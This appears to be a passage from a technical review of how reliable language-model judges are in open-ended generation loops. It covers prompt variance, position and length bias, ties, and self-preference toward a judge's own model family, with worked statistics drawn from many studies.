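score = average + item + prompt + temperature + judge + interactions + random error

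An interaction is an effect of a particular combination of factors. For example, one judge may rate a certain text higher than the other judges do, even if it doesn't give higher ratings overall.

Messing applied this to 150 political texts. Three judges assessed how conservative the texts were, either by rating them from 1 to 5 or by choosing between two. Each version took 54,000 calls (150 texts × 5 prompts × 3 temperatures × 3 judges × 8 repeats).

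| Source of variance | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in the same category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judge model overall | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Judge model combined with item | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Random error | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Everything else, including prompt and temperature | 4.0% | 5.1% |

The two versions also differed in how the questions were set up, so the contrast isn't purely an effect of format. In a separate 141-item test of whether answers were safe, the combination of judge and item accounted for 43.9% of the variance and prompt wording for about 4%.

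These small shares for wording come from a different kind of prompt variation than the large changes in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. Messing's five prompts were close paraphrases, mostly written by a language model, with the same task and answer format. He describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound. Sternlicht and colleagues instead changed the definition of novelty or what the judge knew about the pair. A seemingly minor change of meaning can therefore reverse a judge's verdicts, even though careful paraphrasing may have little effect on them. Neither study measured interestingness, which is a vaguer term, so ratings of it may be more sensitive to paraphrase.

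More items can't correct an error that comes from a fixed prompt. Leaving out temperature and differences between judges, the variance of an average score is

item ÷ N + prompt ÷ V + (item × prompt) ÷ (N × V) + random error ÷ (N × V × R)

Each name stands for the variance from that source (item × prompt is their interaction), N is the number of items, V the number of prompts and R the number of repeats. Suppose the item variance is 1, the prompt variance is 0.04 and the other terms are negligible. With one prompt and 100 items, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 10,000 items it is still just above 0.04, because every item shares the same prompt. In Messing's simulation, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the prompt, judge and temperature narrowed as items were added, and the share that contained the true value fell from 42% to 7%.

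The formula applies to an average over many items, but candidates are admitted to an archive one at a time. If a prompt adds half a point to every score, the order stays the same, and raising the cutoff by half a point corrects for this. No cutoff can correct for a prompt that raises scores only for particular kinds of candidate, because the order changes.

### Sensitivity to small edits

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested much smaller changes to a prompt: typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from answers to exam questions. Here each version of the prompt plays the part of an exam question, and each judged text the part of a student. The chance that a text receives at least score k is

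1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

where q is the text's hidden quality, b is the quality at which the chance of reaching score k is even, and a is how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. All versions of the prompt share the same q for a text, but each has its own a and its own b for every score.

The method gives two measures, prompt consistency and marginal reliability. To calculate prompt consistency, the researchers group the texts by score, measure how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results over the groups. They do this for every version of the prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Lower is better, and they accept values below 0.10. Marginal reliability is the earlier reliability formula applied to the estimated quality, with the average uncertainty of the estimates in place of random error. They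 accept values of at least 0.7.

A judge can pass the reliability test but fail the prompt consistency test. For generated images, reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but every judge failed on prompt consistency, which ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

For one criterion close to interestingness, the judges rated whether a reply in a conversation was "interesting or dull" on a three-point scale. All seven reached acceptable reliability, from 0.70 to 0.87, but several were too sensitive to edits, with GPT-4o at 0.52. A more detailed definition reduced GPT-4o's sensitivity to 0.16, and also asking for reasons reduced it to 0.06. Asking for reasons helped only three judges on this criterion, however, and made four worse, with GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity rising from 0.17 to 0.39. This differs from Choi and colleagues' conclusion that asking for reasons improves consistency further.

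A five-point scale raised reliability for the same criterion to between 0.91 and 0.94. A seven-point scale added little more and made most judges more sensitive to edits. Part of the gain from five points may come from an inconsistency in the three-point prompt, which, as printed, gives the score range as 1 to 5 in one line and 1 to 3 in another.

A model can have good prompt consistency even if editing the prompt changes how many candidates pass a fixed cutoff. If an edit raised every score by one point, the texts would stay in the same groups and the measure would be zero, its best value, but more candidates would pass.

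### Forced choices and ties

When a judge must choose between two equally interesting candidates, random error or bias decides the result. Voting doesn't solve this, because six votes that were independent coin tosses would split 3–3 only 31% of the time, and one of the candidates would win the other 69%. This may explain some of the winners that *The Coin Flip Judge?* found in pairs of answers with nearly equal scores.

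But candidates with equal scores aren't always equally good. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied how judges choose the best of several answers. The judge could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied although the reference standard preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. Direct comparison therefore found real differences that were missing from the scores, but because every pair contained a difference, the result doesn't show what happens when two answers are equally good.

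A tie option means the judge doesn't have to pick a winner between equal items, which is why *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) offers "no preference". But judges may use it too often. In *GenArena* (2026), which compared generated images, judges with a tie option reached only 54.9% accuracy on pairs where people had a preference, compared with 83.9% when they had to choose. A forced choice is always wrong on pairs that people considered equal, so the better format depends on how many pairs are equal. At these accuracies, a judge that recognised 80% of the equal pairs would give more correct verdicts with the tie option once equal pairs made up more than about 27% of the total.

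An open-ended loop also needs a rule for ties. If a new candidate ties with an existing archive entry whose place it would take, keeping the old entry avoids replacing it for no reason. A tie can mean that both candidates are excellent or that both are dull, so a loop that uses comparisons still needs a separate question about whether either deserves a place.

### Averaging over several wordings

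Averaging over several prompts reduces error when the prompts are paraphrases of one question and their errors differ. With five such prompts, the prompt variance in the earlier example falls from 0.04 to 0.008. In Messing's study, adding prompts reduced the variance of the average by only 6.2% for ratings and 5.3% for choices, because his paraphrases differed so little.

He also compared averaged verdicts with those of nine people who had judged which country 50 texts favoured. Single combinations of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, with an average of 77.7%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, which was higher than 73% of the single combinations achieved. Averaging therefore protects a developer from choosing a poor combination, though the best single combinations did better. The test didn't isolate the benefit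 of averaging over wordings.

Averaging scores is misleading when the prompts ask different questions. Suppose the bridge idea scores 8 for being worthwhile and 3 for novelty, while another idea scores 5 and 6. Both average 5.5, even though the bridge idea is more worthwhile and less novel. A loop that needs new material could set a separate minimum for novelty.

Combining a good prompt with a less accurate one can also worsen the results. If GPT-5.4 gave one vote under each of the two short prompts in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, more than 40% of the pairs would end in a tie, because votes under the less accurate prompt would cancel correct votes under the other. Choi and colleagues treat a substantially rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

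A developer can tell the two cases apart by running each wording several times on the same candidates. If scores differ no more between wordings than between reruns of a single wording, averaging across wordings is reasonable. If a candidate reliably scores high on one wording and low on another, more calls won't show which score is right, and the developer has to decide which wording fits the purpose of the archive.

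## Effects of position and length

A judge may favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt (position bias) or the number of words it contains (length bias). Both are systematic errors. Rearranging the prompt can cancel position bias but not length bias, because it doesn't change the candidates' lengths.

### How to measure position bias

A researcher can test whether a judge follows position by asking about each pair twice and swapping the candidates the second time. A judge that follows the content chooses the same candidate both times, while one that follows position chooses the same slot and therefore a different candidate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this change of candidate a position flip. The results below are invented, for 100 pairs and a judge that can't declare a tie.

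| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate both times | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First slot both times | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Second slot both times | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The preferred candidate changed in 40 of the 100 pairs, so the position flip rate is 40%. The first slot won 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%, which is a net position bias of 10 points. Flips toward opposite slots cancel out in the net bias. If the judge had chosen the first slot both times in 20 of the flipped pairs and the second slot both times in the other 20, the net bias would be zero and the flip rate would still be 40%.

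Random error causes some flips too. To separate it, the researcher also repeats each question without swapping. Let p₁ be the chance that the judge chooses a candidate when it stands first, and p₂ the chance that it chooses the same candidate when it stands second. If the runs are independent,

disagreement after a swap − disagreement without a swap = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

where the disagreement without a swap is an average over both orders. Suppose unswapped reruns disagree on 15% of pairs. The difference is then 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, as it would be if order alone decided 25 pairs and had no effect on the other 75. If unswapped reruns also disagreed on 40% of pairs, the flips would be no evidence of position bias.

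When ten candidates are listed in random order, an unbiased judge picks each slot 10% of the time, so a slot's position bias is its share of wins minus 10%. A program can put every candidate in every slot once using only ten of the 3,628,800 possible orders, by moving the first candidate to the end of the list after each call. Each candidate then has the same neighbours in almost every call, so random shuffles are safer if neighbours might affect the verdict.

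### Position effects in subjective choices

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to make choices that have no right answer, between two numbers below 1,000, two common American first names, or two fictional city names. For each kind of item, each model compared 200 pairs in both orders with 50 versions of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. One version asked which item "truly captivates your interest", but the main results average over all 50, so they describe general preference more than interest.

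| Model | Numbers: first slot wins | Names: first slot wins | Cities: first slot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | no result |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, so it must have chosen a different name after the swap in at least 64% of cases. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 left the 82% unchanged, so random sampling doesn't explain it. Yet the model had almost no position bias with city names. The preference for the first name was only one or two points in three of the five models, though Blumer and colleagues describe it as consistent across all of them.

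The direction of the bias can also reverse between tasks. GPT-4o-mini seemed to favour the first answer on 72% of tasks in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. When it compared summaries of articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order in 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and correct for it on another.

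In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The net bias was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, which may have changed the results. Among the judges they tested for agreement between repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B also scored highest, at 0.992, so a developer who only reran the same prompts would have considered it excellent.

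Flip rates vary more between tasks than net bias suggests. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively correct answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. They changed their verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. The evidence is more favourable for research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges trained to compare them gave consistent verdicts in over 85% of cases when the order changed.

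Position bias affects close pairs most. *Judging the Judges*, an early large study by Shi and colleagues (2024), found that the bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* fits this pattern. When it swapped the order of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, the same model still won overall in all ten reruns, but it cautions that order could still affect near-ties.

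Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, found position bias of at most 4 points in five judges and called it negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, and a judge can easily see that two copies of one text are equal. Judging is harder in an open-ended loop, where candidates are often about equally interesting without being identical.

The order in a loop is rarely random unless the developer randomizes it. Suppose a program always puts the archive entry first and the new candidate second. If its judge had the 82% preference for the first slot, an equally interesting candidate would win only 18% of the time, and the archive would hardly change. A judge that favoured the second slot would keep replacing entries with candidates that were no more interesting.

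Pointwise rating scores one item at a time, so two items don't compete for position, but the order of the scoring instructions can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered rubrics, the lists of criteria and scores in a prompt. Even with the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked answer changed 21% to 38% of the time. Some of these changes may be due to random error.

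### Preferences that stay with the candidate

Blumer and colleagues also looked for preferences that don't depend on position. The larger number won 70% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the model. The name more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75%, and names beginning with a vowel won 60% to 76% against names beginning with a consonant. Names with more soft "bouba" sounds, as opposed to sharp "kiki" ones, won only 53% to 62%.

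Some preferences came from how a model had generated the candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list of cities in runs that each had a theme, such as seasons, gemstones or chess. As a judge, it consistently favoured cities from the runs on mythology and ancient history and disfavoured those named after medieval trades or chess. Shuffling the cities before the comparison can't remove this preference, because each city keeps its theme.

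The evidence on length was weak. The longer first name won between 48% and 56% of the time, which is close to even. The longer city name won only 39% to 43% of the time, which Blumer and colleagues call an aversion to long city names. But when they ranked the cities at random and let the higher-ranked city win each pair, the longer name won 42% of the time by chance in one of three such rankings. The position results don't have this problem, because every pair appeared in both orders and a judge with any fixed ranking would choose the first slot exactly half the time.

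### Separating length from content

Length bias means rewarding extra words that add nothing. A correlation between length and score can't establish it, because a longer proposal may be better if the extra words explain a mechanism or describe a decisive test. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that people also tend to prefer longer answers when the content is otherwise equal. A judge that agrees with people in preferring longer texts might therefore be recognising useful detail or sharing a human bias.

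To separate the two explanations, Soumik made 50 pairs in which the longer answer was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the shorter one without any new facts. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +44 points for Llama 3.3 70B, +40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o (−4) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−12) leaned slightly toward the shorter answer, but by only two and six pairs, respectively.

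He also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version contained more information. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so judges that rewarded padding could also detect missing material. But an answer cut off early may look unfinished. Completeness also matters less for interest, since a good idea can be as interesting in 60 words as in 300.

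A stronger test would use three versions of each idea. The first states the idea in 100 words, the second adds 100 words of padding, and the third instead adds 100 words of detail, such as how the idea would work. Competent readers would confirm that only the detail makes the idea more interesting. A judge that responds to content should then rate only the third version higher than the first. Equal increases for both longer versions would indicate that it is responding to length.

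Researchers can also compare texts that people consider equally good. *AudioJudge* did this with spoken chatbot answers, and all the models it tested favoured the longer ones. Where neither controlled versions nor human ties are available, regression can estimate the effect of length from ordinary pairs:

log(chance of choosing X ÷ chance of choosing Y) = position effect + b × (quality of X − quality of Y) + c × (length of X − length of Y)

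Here b is the weight the judge gives to quality and c is its length bias. The estimate of c depends on how accurate the quality ratings are. If they are noisy and better texts tend to be longer, c includes part of the effect of quality and is too high. If the people who supplied the ratings also favor longer texts, c is too low.

Simpler measures can miss length bias. Norman and colleagues correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, and every correlation was below 0.011. The correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.0011, although this model showed the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers that also differed in content, which can hide a preference for length if the longer answers are worse in other ways. They caution that their result comes from one prompt and doesn't show that length bias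 has disappeared.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), judges instructed to disregard length rated the longer of two research proposals as more novel only about 30% of the time. But length depended heavily on which system had written the proposal, with one system averaging 931 words and another 2,175. If the wordier systems had less novel ideas, a judge with no length bias would produce the same result. Across topics, each system's average score rose very slightly as its proposals became longer relative to their rivals, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.21. These results therefore show no clear length bias in either direction.

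*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on stories written by people, a judge matched human ratings much better on a quality closely related to length and detail than on creativity, where the rank correlation was 0.23. A loop using this judge would therefore select more reliably for detail than for creativity, though the result doesn't prove that the judge rewarded length.

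A preference for formatting can look like a preference for length, because longer proposals often contain more headings and lists. Soumik gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. Four judges favoured the markdown version by 40 to 76 points, and the fifth, GPT-4o, favoured it by 10. Two human readers chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. A program can avoid this effect by converting every candidate to plain text before judging.

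### Remedies

Shuffling the candidates counteracts position bias because it changes which candidate benefits. If a short candidate and a long one are equally interesting, one judge might choose whichever comes first 80% of the time, while another might choose the longer one 80% of the time.

| Judge | Short candidate wins if always first | Short candidate wins if the order is random |
|---|---|---|
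| Favours the first slot | 80% | 50% |
| Favours longer text | 20% | 20% |

Randomizing the order of the candidates turns position bias into random error. Neither candidate benefits from position on average, and averaging over several calls reduces the error. A single verdict is still unreliable because it depends on which order was drawn. Randomizing doesn't change length bias, because the longer candidate is longer in either position.

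The program has to shuffle again for every call. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles that did not do this. The system generated up to 29 candidate solutions, put them all in one prompt, and called GPT-5.2 three times to choose the two most likely to be correct. Land reports that the candidates were in the same order in all three calls, so any preference for a particular position would affect all three votes. He didn't measure this effect, but he suggests shuffling between calls as a natural improvement. Even with the fixed order, this method solved seven more test cases than a majority vote among the candidates.

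*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) ranked research ideas from four systems, using a new random order in each of three rounds of judging for each of 100 starting points. Position effects largely cancel in a system's average over 300 rankings, but they cancel less well for a single idea, which is what an admission decision concerns, because its rank comes from only three orders.

Asking about each pair equally often in both orders, as Sternlicht and colleagues did, puts each candidate first exactly half the time. A common rule accepts a winner only if both orders agree and otherwise declares a tie. For the two equally interesting candidates above, the judge that favours the first slot would choose different candidates in the two orders 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the rule would correctly give a tie. The judge that favours longer text would choose the long candidate in both orders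 64% of the time, and the rule would wrongly accept that candidate as the winner.

The rule can lower agreement with the correct answer when one candidate is clearly better. Soumik found that it raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. One answer in each LLMBar pair is always better but the other is superficially attractive, so every tie counted as an error. A more careful prompt can reduce ties. When Claude Sonnet 4 also had to reason step by step and score separate criteria, its share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%.

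None of the prompting and voting methods that Soumik compared reduced length bias in every judge. Controlling length before judging is more effective, for example by having the generator describe every idea in 100 to 150 words. This also prevents long descriptions from becoming examples for later candidates. Existing candidates need rewriting to fit, which takes an extra call and can remove the detail that made an idea interesting. A developer should therefore check a sample of the rewrites against the originals. Subtracting a fixed penalty per word takes less computation, but it also penalises candidates whose extra words explain something.

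## Preference for outputs of the same model family

Many open-ended loops use one model as both generator and judge. The AI Scientist does this most directly, because its model rates an idea in the same reply that proposes it. If models overrate their own text, such a loop will accept too many candidates, and a loop with several generators will favour the generator most similar to the judge.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or its model family above equally good text from other sources. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training, such as Qwen or Llama. The definition excludes cases where a judge correctly rates its own text as better. These cases are harder to exclude from a measurement, because there is no independent scale for how good or interesting a text is. Much of the disagreement between studies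 comes from how they handle this problem.

### Separating preference from quality

In the invented ratings below, judges from two families score ideas from both families from 1 to 10.

| | Ideas from family A | Ideas from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge from family B | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Both judges score family A's ideas higher than family B's, so family A's ideas are probably better. Judge A's full-point preference for its own family therefore probably overstates its self-preference, and judge B's lower scores for its own family don't rule self-preference out. Comparing the two judges' scores for the same ideas accounts for the difference in quality. Family A's ideas get 0.4 points more from judge A than from judge B, and family B's ideas get 0.2 points more from judge B than from judge A, so the average bonus for a judge's own family is 0.3 points. If one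 judge gives higher scores to all ideas, this average doesn't change, because one difference rises and the other falls by the same amount.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to general chatbot answers from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges rated text from other models in their family but never their own. Along the rows, Qwen seemed to favour its family by 16.0 percentage points and Yi seemed to disfavour its family by 0.4. Within columns, the bonus was 7.6 points for both. Across the four families, it ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. It did not shrink when the researchers used human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to control for quality.

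*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports similar results for models that handle images as well as text. Nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed a preference for outputs from the same family.

### The early finding and two explanations

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to the problem in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which used summaries of news articles. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), leading models could recognise their own summaries and also favoured them. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more, and further training strengthened both effects. This suggested that a judge rates its own text higher because it recognises it.

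Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different mechanism the same year. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model wrote it by choosing probable words. If they are right, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, and would equally favour text from another model that was just as predictable.

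Awuni and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. On average, a judge gave each token of text from its own family about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since texts that are easy to predict may also share something else that the judge rewards.

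### The dispute over size

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference against reference judgments from three models outside the families they tested. Their score is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the reference judges pick it

Chen and colleagues asked for each verdict with the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The score is the percentage of the time a model picked its own answers minus the percentage of the time the reference judges picked them. In one pairing, Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and the reference judges picked them 54.5% of the time, so the score was −2.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points before its developer trained it to follow instructions and 0.2 afterwards. In a series of Qwen 2.5 models judged against Llama 3.1 70B, the score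 fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased. The reference judgments are approximate, since they matched human choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

A judge that guesses can also get a high self-preference score. Suppose a very small model's answers are better than a large model's only 8% of the time. If the small model judges by guessing, it will choose its own answers half the time and score 42 points (50 minus 8), even though it has no preference for its own text.

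Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made this objection and built a control group to test it. They re-ran four earlier studies, including those of Chen and of Panickssery, as follows:

1. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer anyway.
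3. They found a substitute, an answer to the same question from a different model that was also worse than the reference answer.
4. They had the judge compare the substitute with the reference answer and recorded the probability that it voted for the substitute.
5. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

If a judge votes for its own worse answer 40% of the time and for the substitute 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The other 35 points are errors the judge makes regardless of which model wrote the answer.

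On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With it accounted for, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for the substitutes, the reverse of the 2024 finding.

The 89.6% reduction appears to be a plain average over 50 combinations of model and task, excluding the news summaries. A bias that falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so negative biases offset positive ones. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the main conclusion still holds.

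The control also reverses the pattern across model sizes. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions that Chen and colleagues also used.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
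| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge performed close to chance in both comparisons. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own text.

More of the bias also remains on tasks without a single right answer, which are closer to judging interest. The control reduced the bias by an average of about 99% on mathematics problems, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on a test of truthfulness. On these less clear-cut tasks, other models decided which answer was worse, so their errors affect the result. The control could also hide some family preference, because a substitute from the judge's own family would get the same bonus, which the subtraction would then remove.

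In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor their own answers over others of similar quality. Two other models scored the answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions on a ten-point scale, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as how often a judge picked its own answer both times, minus how often it picked a designated answer both times when other models had written the two answers.

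Of 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so a loop that used it as both generator and judge might be too strict.

These estimates also depend on imperfect quality scores. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline fails to remove a judge's general preferences in style, which Yang and colleagues intended it to do. It treats each of the two outside answers in turn as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A judge that likes numbered lists and writes many of them would still seem to favour its own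 answers.

The strongest recent evidence for a large bias comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

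Guessing alone doesn't explain this result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would raise a weak answer but lower a strong one. If all eight judges were equally noisy, these changes would cancel out, yet even the judges with the strongest answers favoured their own. A more plausible explanation is that a model repeats its mistakes when judging, since one that recommends the wrong drug will probably also mark that drug as correct. This would still count as self-preference, but it would have little to do with style or recognition. Judgments of interest could be affected in the same way if a model proposes an idea because of an attractive but false assumption and then accepts that assumption when judging the idea.

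### Effects of authorship labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and how worthwhile the story would be to tell. All selections used the list's own sentences, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had made them.

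When the selections were unlabelled, seven of the ten judges scored their own higher on average. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the difference was 0.003 points. The models still had recognisable habits in what they chose, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The judges may not have detected those habits, or may not have given higher scores for them.

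The researchers then labelled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. Six judges, but not the others, both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

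### Evidence from research ideas

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a common style. On scales from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.244 points, its excitement score by 0.206 and its overall score by 0.196, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.116. Excitement is the closest of these to interestingness, so the result applies fairly directly to a system like *The AI Scientist*, where the conversation shows that the model has just proposed the idea.

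Actual authorship had no significant effect in this test. This is weak evidence that judges don't favor their own proposals when authorship is unlabeled, because the researchers matched each judge's proposals with others that the judge had already scored about equally. If a judge had overrated its own proposals in those earlier scores, the matching would have hidden this bias.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, measured the unlabelled bias for five judges of research proposals. IdeaScientist is a program that looks for gaps in existing research and adapts methods from other fields to fill them. The judges rated novelty and proposal quality, including soundness and likely impact, but not interestingness. The bias measure is

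excess self-preference = (judge's score for its own family's system − other judges' average for that system) − judge's average difference from the others across all systems

For example, suppose a judge gives its own family's system 80 and the other judges give it 75, a difference of 5 points. If the judge's scores are 3 points higher than the others' on average, its excess self-preference is 2 points. Liu and colleagues describe the bias of Qwen3.6-27B as negligible and lower than that of Claude 4.8 Opus, which is partly why they chose Qwen3.6-27B as their main judge.

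The result is encouraging for single judges, but the measure can't detect a bias that all five judges share. Qwen3.6-27B also scored the proposals used to train IdeaScientist, so the program may have learned what this judge scores highly. Qwen3.6-27B rated the trained version slightly above the untrained one, 74.6 to 73.5. In blind comparisons, people also chose the trained version more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

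### What the bias does in a loop

If all candidates come from the judge's model family and each gets the same bonus, their order stays the same but more of them pass a fixed cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean, so that 16% of candidates should pass. A bonus of 0.3 standard deviations raises this to 24%, so the archive grows 50% faster because it also admits weaker candidates. Raising the cutoff corrects the error, as it does when a prompt raises every score. A rule that admits the top tenth of each batch isn't affected.

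The bonus probably varies between candidates. If judges favour predictable text, then the more conventional an idea is, the larger its bonus, even when one model wrote all the candidates. This would lower the rank of some of the hard-to-predict ideas that an open-ended search is meant to find. None of the studies above tested this directly.

When several families compete, even a constant bonus changes who wins. Suppose two ideas are equally interesting and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the judge adds 0.3 to the idea from its own family, that idea wins with probability

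Φ(0.3 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 58%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. The judge's family would win 58 of 100 such pairs instead of 50, and the extra winners could then lead to more candidates like them in later rounds.

Two results suggest a realistic size for the bias. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, judges gave their own family's answers 55.1% of the support, equivalent to a bonus of about 0.18 standard deviations. The label effect on excitement was 0.206 points. If the random error had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this effect would equal a bonus of 0.34 standard deviations and give a win rate of about 60%.

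As with length bias, repeating the ratings makes the outcome worse. If the program averaged nine independent ratings of each idea, ideas from the judge's model family would win 74% of the pairs.

A judge's preference for its own model family has a larger effect when the cutoff is stricter. If two families submit equal numbers of equally good candidates and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to its own family's scores, that family makes up 60% of the admitted candidates at a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean, and 66% at two standard deviations.

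### Remedies

Using a judge from a different model family than the generator removes the bias toward the generator's family. This works best when all the candidates come from one family. If families A and B both supply candidates, a judge from B shifts the advantage to B, so the loop needs a judge from a third family. The new judge must also be competent, since a small bias in a good judge may do less harm than the random errors of a poor one.

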